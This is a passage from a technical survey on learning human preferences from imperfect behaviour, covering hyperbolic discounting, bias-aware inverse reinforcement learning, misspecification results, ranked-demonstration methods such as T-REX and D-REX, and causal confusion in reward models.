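Bernheim concedes more by giving up the idea of true preferences. He still distinguishes informed choices from misinformed ones, but accepts that informed choices may conflict. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we ask, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. This avoids inventing an exact figure, but a wide range may be of little help to anyone making a decision.

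Infante and colleagues discuss a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions. The method estimates how the patient weighted probabilities and losses, then replaces those weights with the ones that expected utility theory prescribes. Infante and colleagues deny that this uncovers what the patient really wanted, but they would accept it as a way of making inconsistent data usable, as long as nobody describes the changes as corrections of the patient's errors.

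### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have a related reason to doubt that people always have a preference before they are asked. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two apparently equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* gives choosing and pricing as an example.

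Suppose one bet offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and another a 10 percent chance of $90. Both pay $9 on average. In a typical preference reversal, someone chooses the safer bet when offered the two together, but names a higher price for the riskier one when valuing each separately. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to ask what someone prefers, so we can't just treat one answer as unbiased and discard the other.

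If people construct preferences in this way, the word "mistake" should be used more narrowly. A choice can't misrepresent a preference that didn't exist until the person chose, but it can still rest on a false belief or conflict with something else the person thinks. Constructing preferences also doesn't make them arbitrary. Someone may have no exact price for a bet and still always prefer a larger prize to a smaller one at the same odds.

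So we can be confident that Ruth is making a mistake if she thinks her cigarettes are harmless and would stop if she knew they weren't. We can't be as confident if she knows the risks but weighs an evening cigarette against her future health differently on Sunday and Monday. She may have no settled view of how much each matters, and if so, anyone who calls one day's answer the mistake is choosing for her.

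## Can a learner model human biases and correct for them?

A learner can correct for a bias if it has an accurate model of it. Someone also has to decide that the pattern is a bias, and people disagree about whether impatience is one. The example below assumes that a person's real preferences are the ones they would have if waiting made no difference.

### An impatient eater

Suppose someone is walking to a food court. When they arrive, they can have a doughnut, which is worth 5 to them, or wait one more step for a hot lunch worth 8. They discount hyperbolically, which here means dividing each option's value by 1 plus the number of steps until they get it.

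| Where the person is | Doughnut | Lunch | Which they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps away | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/5 = 1.6 | Lunch |
| At the food court | 5/1 = 5 | 8/2 = 4 | Doughnut |

So they set out for lunch and end up with a doughnut. Someone who discounted by the same fraction for each step of waiting would never switch, because three extra steps would shrink both values by the same factor.

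If the person's choices also have Boltzmann noise with β = 1, and the doughnut's discounted value at the food court is 1 higher than the lunch's, the person takes the doughnut on about 73 visits out of 100. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and ignores discounting takes the logarithm of 73/27, gets 1.0, and concludes that the doughnut is worth 1 more than the lunch, when the lunch is actually worth 3 more.

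Suppose the person also orders in advance, from three steps away, on another 100 days. The lunch is then ahead by 0.35, so they order it about 59 times. The Boltzmann learner's data now include 86 lunch choices out of 200. Its estimate still puts the doughnut ahead, by about 0.3, and it treats the difference between the two sets of choices as chance.

A learner that models the discounting can use that difference. If D is the value of the doughnut and L the value of the lunch, the choices at the food court imply that D − L/2 = 1, and the advance orders imply that L/5 − D/4 = 0.35. The only solution is D = 5 and L = 8.

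This learner needed both sets of choices, because a doughnut worth 1 and a lunch worth 0 would explain the choices at the food court equally well. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves the broader point that, for people who discount hyperbolically, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward function to identify the best policy.

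### Inferring beliefs and biases together

In practice, a learner won't know how steeply someone discounts, or whether they discount at all. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers this along with the person's preferences and beliefs.

The model describes a person by how much they value each outcome, what they believe about the world, how noisy their choices are and how steeply they discount delayed outcomes. It divides an outcome's value by 1 + k × delay, so a higher k means more impatience. The person either doesn't discount, is a Naive discounter who expects to rank the options later as they do now, or is a Sophisticated discounter who foresees being tempted and plans around it.

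For each combination of these features, the program calculates how likely the observed actions would be and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

Evans and colleagues tried modeling and correcting for biases in a small simulated town. A Naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops to eat at a donut store on the way. A Sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the store. After seeing the Naive walker's route, the program concluded that the walker was either very noisy or Naive. If the walker was Naive, they had to value the cafe more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not much more, because they gave in to the donuts.

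If the program doesn't assume that the walker knows which places are open, it can also explain the longer route as an attempt to reach a noodle shop that the walker didn't know was closed. The program kept this explanation alongside the one about temptation and assigned a probability to each.

Three experiments tested whether people draw conclusions similar to the program's. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe, and then rated explanations for one of the two routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. The three leading kinds of explanation for each route were the same for people and the program, and in both cases false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

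In the third, 50 people saw a walker end up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the subjects thought so too. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts. But 54 percent of 50 people is 27 against 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The walker was fictional, so neither answer could be checked against real preferences. Evans and colleagues called for better ways to evaluate such programs.

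Researchers have since extended this approach to limited attention. Rawat and Rust describe a method that estimates a person's rewards together with their cost of acquiring information. For example, someone who stays on an expensive electricity tariff may like the supplier, or may find it too much trouble to compare tariffs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on research into how attention affects the simplified picture of a situation that people use when they plan.

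### When a bias helps the learner

An impatient person can reveal more about their preferences than a patient one. If there is no noise, a patient person chooses the lunch every time, whether it is worth 6 or 600, so the learner finds out only that the lunch is better than the doughnut. The impatient person takes the doughnut at the food court, which shows that the lunch is worth less than twice as much as the doughnut. One step earlier they prefer the lunch, which shows that it is worth more than one and a half times as much.

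In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations. They started from the standard planning equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. They then changed one part at a time to simulate biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The learner knew the bias and had to work out which of 64 reward functions the demonstrator had. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one, at some strength of every bias but one. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses.

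In one test, a simulated driver with one of four reward functions had to merge into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved almost the same under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which one it had. When it planned only three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. On average, the three-step driver's behavior gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

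The learner got this benefit because it had the right model. When it treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, but Chan and colleagues note that a precise model is needed to gain from a bias. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the learner inferred.

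### Decisions under uncertainty

Uncertainty can also make choices more informative. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If it were always clear whether a patient was having a heart attack, all sensible doctors would make the same decisions, and we couldn't tell how they weighed a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment.

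Let c be the loss from an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the loss from a missed heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. A doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c. If the doctor treats patients with a 20 percent chance of a heart attack but not those with a 10 percent chance, c lies between 0.1 and 0.2, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack between four and nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

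Laidlaw and Russell calculate that about 74 decisions are enough for a learner to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence if patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only a tenth as many patients are close to the doctor's threshold, the learner needs ten times as many decisions.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic errors. Suppose a busy doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A learner that knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and find the threshold as before. If the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it can still recover c under certain conditions, but halving the error takes roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

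However, the learner has to know the real probabilities, and so does the doctor, given the information they use. A doctor who wants to treat at a 20 percent risk, but thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, will treat when the real risk is 10 percent. The learner would mistake this false belief for a greater fear of missing a heart attack.

### Learning the bias from data

Modeling the wrong bias can be worse than modeling none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

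Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning the planner. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and predict the demonstrator's moves. A learner free to choose any planner can explain any behavior with any reward function, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They then added one of two further assumptions. In one version of the method, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network on simulated optimal behavior and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

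They tested these methods on twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. The scores below show how much of the maximum reward someone would get by acting on the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% |
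| Network that learns the planner, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting from optimal behavior | 86% |
| Network that learns the planner without either assumption | 3% |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 72% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning with a neural network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This fits the results for the six demonstrators without noise. The exact calculation (last row) scored between 88 and 99 percent for all six and beat the learned planners every time. But it scored only 9 percent for two of the noisy demonstrators, and its overall average was lower than that of either successful learned planner. Learning the planner was the safer choice for a learner that didn't know how noisy the demonstrator was.

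The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is strong, as the paper acknowledges, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' method, which needs no planner, depends on a similar assumption.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No model of a person will be perfect, so we need to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in the worst case, a small error can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. Their theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards is more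 than half the largest possible. This error can be arbitrarily large if the rewards are unbounded.

The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing their behavior at exactly the recorded actions. Such a demonstrator would be like a driver who is specially drawn to turning the wheel 14.2 degrees, but not 14.1 or 14.3. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for cases where the probability of each action is "strongly log-concave" in the rewards. Roughly, this condition rules out someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding. When the condition holds, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, on average, and c measures how strongly the condition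 holds. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

They then tested this with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers changed the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot towards one that imitated these players, the learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This is good evidence that better models help, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer.

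Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the learner's model of the person are harmless if the learner sees the person's whole policy. If the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation, a Boltzmann learner will identify the best actions, even if it is wrong about how often the person chooses the others. The impatient eater doesn't meet this condition, because they usually choose the doughnut at the food court.

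Ranking every policy correctly is harder than finding the best one. A Boltzmann learner can do this if its only error is the value of β, since a wrong β multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. It has no such guarantee if anything else is wrong. A learner that assumes the person is perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error.

Skalse and Abate also showed that the standard models guarantee the correct optimal policy only if they use exactly the right discount rate. They later proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that even a tiny error in the discount rate, or about what each action leads to, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They had earlier thought that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably lead to nearly correct conclusions.

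For example, suppose a learner assumes that a reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step of waiting. A reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later then cancel out, so the learner can't tell from behavior whether the person's reward function includes this pair. But if the person's rewards lose 9 percent per step, the pair amounts to a net loss of 10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the net loss would be 10,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

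Skalse and Abate also criticize Hong and colleagues for using squared error to measure how wrong an inferred reward is. If someone's reward for an outcome is 0.001 and the learner infers −0.001, the squared error is tiny even though the learner has the preference backwards. Conversely, if the learner infers 1,000 times the correct reward for every outcome, the squared error may be huge even though every ranking is right.

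These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee and do not show that large errors are common. A learner could rule out strange deals like the one in the room by restricting the reward functions it considers, though it might then exclude the true one. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary biases do less damage than the worst case, but they involved simple tasks and few unknown rewards.

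### Missing information and long-term plans

A learner can also infer the wrong preferences because it lacks information about what a person can do or remember. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner treats an unavailable action as available, it may infer that the person wanted to avoid that action. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, it may infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

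Long-term plans are difficult for a learner partly because the records are incomplete. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they pass or the internship they get as a result. Most data also covers many people for a short time each, so it is hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

Even with complete records, a learner that tries only to predict behavior may infer the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all 100, but it will score lower if it gets two days wrong for some other reason. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that reveal most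 about the person's goals.

Shah and colleagues found that a learner can predict behavior well even when the rewards it infers are bad. For the optimal demonstrator, the planner learned without either extra assumption inferred almost useless rewards, but it predicted 72 percent of moves correctly on new maps, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from optimal behavior.

One way to help with long-term plans is to model why people value things. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A standard IRL learner might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the vaccine's value from the difference she thinks it makes to other things she cares about. If she thinks it reduces her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent, and avoiding flu is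 worth 50 to her, the vaccine is worth 3. A learner that models her reasons this way can also predict that she won't want a vaccine that doesn't work.

Knowing what someone values also helps a learner spot their mistakes. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A learner that knows he hates anchovies has evidence that he made a mistake. Language models have a lot of general knowledge about what people tend to want and believe, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines such models with methods that infer goals from actions. But a learner that relies on what people usually want may be too quick to treat an unusual choice as a mistake, for example if Ben has decided to try anchovies again.

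## What do ranked demonstrations add?

Someone who drives badly can often still tell which of their drives went best. If they rank their attempts, a learner can look for what changes between the worse and better ones. The learner doesn't need a model of the person's biases, and it can learn something even if every attempt was poor.

### Three drives

Suppose a beginner drives along a straight road three times, and the car stalls after 1, 2 and 3 km. They rank the longest drive first and the shortest last. A program that imitated all three drives would cover about 2 km on average. A program that used the ranking could infer that longer drives are better and try to go further than 3 km, although none of the demonstrations shows how.

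Let w be the reward for each kilometer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the beginner prefers the 3 km drive to the 2 km one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), and the 2 km drive to the 1 km one with the same probability. They prefer the 3 km drive to the 1 km one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2w)). The probability that all three comparisons come out as they did is about 47 percent if w = 1, 12.5 percent if w = 0 and less than 1 percent if w = −1. So the ranking is evidence against a reward function that gives every outcome the same reward. Without a ranking, that reward function fits any behavior.

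But we can't tell from the ranking how far the beginner wants to go. Someone heading for any point more than 2.5 km along the road, such as a cafe 3.2 km away, would rank the drives in the same order. A program that drives past 3 km does so on the assumption that the trend continues.

A ranking can also help show why the driver brakes late. If slow reflexes are the cause, the driver will probably rank their smoother stops above their late ones. A driver who likes hard braking will do the opposite.

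### How T-REX works

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). T-REX looks for a reward function that explains why some attempts rank above others, whereas most IRL methods look for one that makes the demonstrator seem close to optimal.

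A neural network first predicts a reward for each moment of an attempt, and the learner adds these up. Call the total S₁ for the worse of two attempts and S₂ for the better one. The network's loss on that pair is

−log [ exp(S₂) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) ].

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to whole attempts. If the network gives a score of 2 to the worse attempt and 3 to the better one, the loss is 0.31, and if the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss over all the pairs.

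Twelve attempts at a video game give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to interpret images. Brown and colleagues therefore trained it on about 6,000 pairs of short fragments, each 50 to 100 observations long. Each fragment inherits the rank of the attempt it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a better attempt can include stretches of worse play. In most games, they also required the fragment from the better attempt to start no earlier than the other, which encourages the network to predict higher rewards as a game goes on.

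Finally, a reinforcement learning program practices the game and tries to maximize the predicted reward. It never sees the real score.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. In one test they ranked the attempts by true score, and in another they used comparisons by paid labelers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Labelers' accuracy | T-REX with labelers' ranking |
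|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high as that demonstration in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

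T-REX's most impressive score, on Q*bert, is weak evidence that it learned the aim of the game. Its reward function poorly predicted the scores of better games. The program did well because it found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

T-REX scored zero on Hero, a game in which the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. *SPLASH!* (2025), which adapts this line of work to longer tasks, suggests that T-REX struggles with such games partly because their different sections are hard to compare.

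Results on simulated robots were also mixed. When T-REX learned from the worst set of demonstrations of a two-legged runner, the runner covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 in the best of those demonstrations. A four-legged robot trained with T-REX covered only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

Almost all the demonstrators in these experiments were half-trained programs. They performed badly because they lacked skill, but people also make mistakes for other reasons. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices playing five games, and T-REX beat the best novice in three. It failed on Ms. Pac-Man and on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 against the best novice's 2,600. Even in this test, the ranking came from the true scores, so we don't know how well the novices would have ranked their own games.

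### How wrong can the ranking be?

To test T-REX with imperfect rankings, Brown and colleagues took nine ranked attempts by a one-legged hopping robot and randomly swapped adjacent attempts in the ranking. Performance held up until about 15 percent of the pairs (roughly 5 of 36) were in the wrong order.

The paid labelers made more mistakes than that. They read a short description of each game's goal and watched videos of two attempts side by side. Each pair received six labels and was ranked by the majority answer, or left out if the vote was tied or the majority was unsure. Their answers were only 63 to 88 percent accurate in seven of the games, and 59 percent in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

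Ranking accuracy doesn't fully explain where the method succeeded. It did well on Beam Rider, where 63 percent of the pairs were ranked correctly, and badly on Pong, where 80 percent were. Which pairs are wrong probably matters too. Confusing two almost equally good attempts does little harm, but if labelers all mistook flashy play for good play, they would bias the learned reward toward flashy play. Random swaps don't test for that kind of error.

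### Making a ranking by adding noise

Ranking is tedious, and many old recordings have no ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proposed a way to produce one automatically. The method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first trains a program to imitate the demonstrator. It then makes the imitator act randomly some fraction of the time, such as 25, 50 or 75 percent. D-REX ranks the attempts made with less randomness above those made with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

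D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the imitator worse. Both assumptions held up well in the tasks Brown and colleagues tried. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong, again counting the best of three training runs. D-REX's huge score on Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game, and its average improvement across the other Atari games was 39 percent. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which estimates demonstrators' expertise without any ranking, warns that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

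The method can remove random slips, but the imitator repeats systematic errors. The impatient eater from the previous section prefers lunch when planning ahead but takes the doughnut on 73 of 100 visits to the food court. An imitator would also take it about 73 times. If half its choices were random, it would take the doughnut about 62 times, and if all of them were, 50 times. D-REX would rank these three policies from best to worst in that order, and so learn the eater's bias as a preference for doughnuts.

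Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator's average performance. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible policy by more than

d + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, and d measures how differently the learned policy and the best policy behave. If e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the second term is 2, so even if d is zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement over a demonstrator who falls short of the best policy by 1. Improvement is easier to guarantee when the demonstrator is worse, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

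Another of their results helps explain why a few rankings can be so informative. On average, each random comparison halves the range of reward functions that remain possible, so seven are enough to remove 99 percent of the original range. Real comparisons are less informative when the attempts are similar, since all three drives along the same road may leave the same question open.

### Keeping more than one reward function

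T-REX and D-REX each learn a single reward function, even when many fit the ranking. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, or B-REX, which keeps a large sample of reward functions instead. B-REX represents the reward as a weighted sum of 64 features that a network has already learned from the demonstrations, then samples sets of weights, favoring those that make the observed ranking likely. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

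We can then see how a policy scores under the whole sample of reward functions. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the game timed out and had a higher average predicted reward than four policies that played. But under the least favorable 5 percent of the reward functions, its predicted reward was −1,557 or lower, compared with 31.5 for the best of the four. The low figure was a useful warning, since doing nothing earned no points.

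Judging policies by their worst case was less helpful in Breakout. A policy that scored 401 had a worst-case figure of −370, while one that never released the ball had a figure of 1. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the sampled reward functions still included some that penalized success unlike anything in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues then added one attempt by each policy to the ranking, with the high-scoring policy's at the top and the idle policy's at the bottom. The worst-case figures changed to 289 and −13.5, which put the policies in the right order.

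B-REX assumes that the ranker follows the Bradley–Terry model and that some combination of its 64 features describes what the person wants. If those features leave out something important, none of the sampled reward functions can include it, and the sample may show little sign of a problem.

### Features that merely accompany a high rank

Suppose the 3 km drive also used the most fuel and the 1 km drive the least. A reward for burning fuel then fits the ranking as well as a reward for distance. A program trained on the fuel reward might park and rev the engine. Researchers call this error causal confusion, because the learner rewards something that accompanies success but isn't what the person values.

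T-REX's designers had to guard against a simple version of it. They hid the score and the number of remaining lives from the network in every Atari game so that it couldn't just learn to read them. In some games they also covered other parts of the display, such as the car's position in the Enduro race.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that the problem can persist even with a lot of accurate data. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

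| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun because faster movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and spinning let it move much faster than in any of the examples. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then continued behind the head. Nearly all the examples had approached from the front, so the model had learned that further in that direction was better.

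The model was highly accurate on new pairs despite both problems, because those pairs came from the same kind of behavior as the training data. Reinforcement learning then led the robots into situations where the model's predictions were wrong. Any method meant to outperform its demonstrations carries this risk, since it relies on the learned reward in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

In one test, wrong labels made the resulting policies much worse, even though the simulated labelers, who followed the Boltzmann formula, got fewer than 3 percent of the pairs wrong. This seems to conflict with T-REX's tolerance of 15 percent. One possible explanation is that the hopping robot mainly had to move forward, which is simple to learn. With enough data, Tien and colleagues found much less confusion in another task that depended almost entirely on forward speed.

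### Proposed remedies

If someone knows which features are irrelevant, they can remove them. Taking out the joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching arm. Removing features couldn't fix the feeding robot, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward has to depend on.

Another approach is to train a policy on the learned reward and collect rankings of its behavior, as B-REX did in Breakout. Tien and colleagues repeated this for 50 rounds on their own tasks, but the policies remained poor. They also tried penalizing behavior that differed from the training data, which made performance worse.

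Choosing the comparisons more carefully may help. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded attempts all stop at the goal, a learner may conclude that calm water is the aim and reward the agent for standing still anywhere. The paper's method queries the attempts that should most reduce its uncertainty, and uses the answers to place each one in a complete ranking. On a version of the task with lava in the way, it averaged 17.7, against 8.7 for the standard method. The evidence is modest because each method had only five runs. The method may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one error can misplace an attempt relative to many others.

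People can also say why they prefer something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who always chooses a large red box over a small blue one. The choices alone don't show whether size or color matters to the person, but the reason "because the box is larger" does. The paper's method trains the reward model to account for each choice using the features that match the stated reason.

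The test swapped the colors of cubes after training. When the models worked from camera images and trained on two tasks, the standard model judged only 17 percent of the picking comparisons correctly after the swap. The best version with reasons judged 71 percent correctly, and training on four tasks raised this to 96 percent. However, all the tests were simulations, and a program supplied the reasons. A real person might give the wrong reason, such as praising a drive for its smoothness when they liked the view.

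The same confusion can affect language models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers often collect comparisons from users who choose their own questions, so the type of question can be correlated with what the user values. In one of its datasets, responses to some prompts were judged for helpfulness and responses to others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on such data may learn to apply each standard only to the type of prompt it was paired with.

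### Attempts that are hard to rank

Some recent methods need less ranking, or none. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranked subset of recorded attempts and uses it to score the rest. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses no ranking. It tries to outdo the demonstrator by training the learner to reduce how far it falls short of clearly beating the demonstrations on a set of costs.

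Ranking isn't much use when demonstrators are equally good at different things. Twenty delivery drivers might each know a different shortcut and be equally slow overall. Nobody could rank them, but together they know all the shortcuts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator's performance could be from the best possible, and keeping only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

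In a simulated maze with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one, the error of the reward inferred by Kim and colleagues' method fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with twenty. The error of a standard method that assumes noisy choices fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. Kim and colleagues also proved that methods like T-REX can retain a substantial error in cases where theirs has almost none. But their method may rule out the true reward if someone sets a limit too low. They suggest treating unknown limits as settings to adjust.

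### Trusting the ranker

T-REX can correct for a demonstrator's lack of skill because it relies on the ranker's judgment instead. This is often an improvement, since many people who can't do a backflip can recognize a good one. But a ranking is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it: a ranker who preferred the worst attempts but consistently put them last would produce the same ranking.

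More realistically, the ranker may make the same mistake as the demonstrator. A driver who misjudges distances at dusk may misjudge them again when watching a video of the drive. Labelers who compare AI outputs can make such errors too, and some reward models are designed to allow for them.

The ranking may also depend on when the person makes it. The impatient eater might rank the doughnut days highest if asked at the food court, and the lunch days highest if asked the next morning. T-REX would learn a different reward from each list, and it cannot identify which list contains the mistake.

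## What does weighting demonstrations by quality achieve?

A learner can use judgments of quality without inferring a reward function. It imitates the demonstrators but gives the better demonstrations more weight. In the example of the beginner's three drives, it would mostly copy the 3 km one. It would then cover about 3 km, because weighting changes how often the learner copies each recorded action but adds no new ones. But the learner doesn't have to guess whether driving further would be better.

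### From confidence scores to weights

Professional basketball players lose the ball about 14 times a game, so a program that learned from recordings of their games would learn to make the same mistakes. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* to argue for confidence scores. Many fans who could never play at that level can still recognize a bad pass, so they could provide the scores.

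Let x stand for a situation together with the demonstrator's action in it, and let p(x) be the share of the recordings that x makes up. Wu and colleagues assume that a fraction α of the recordings comes from one good policy and the rest from worse ones. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that x came from the good policy. By Bayes' rule, the share of x in the good policy's own behavior is

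r(x) · p(x) / α.

Suppose drivers approaching a red light do one of three things.

| Action | Share of recordings, p(x) | Confidence, r(x) | r(x) · p(x) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Brake slightly late | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Brake very late | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.57, which is α. Dividing each product by 0.57 gives the new shares, so very late braking falls from 20 percent of the behavior to about 4 percent. If a strict scorer halved every score, α would halve as well and the new shares would stay the same.

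The score of 0.1 for very late braking depends on someone's judgment that it is bad driving. For drivers who like hard braking, the weighting removes a preference instead of a mistake.

### Two ways to use a few scores

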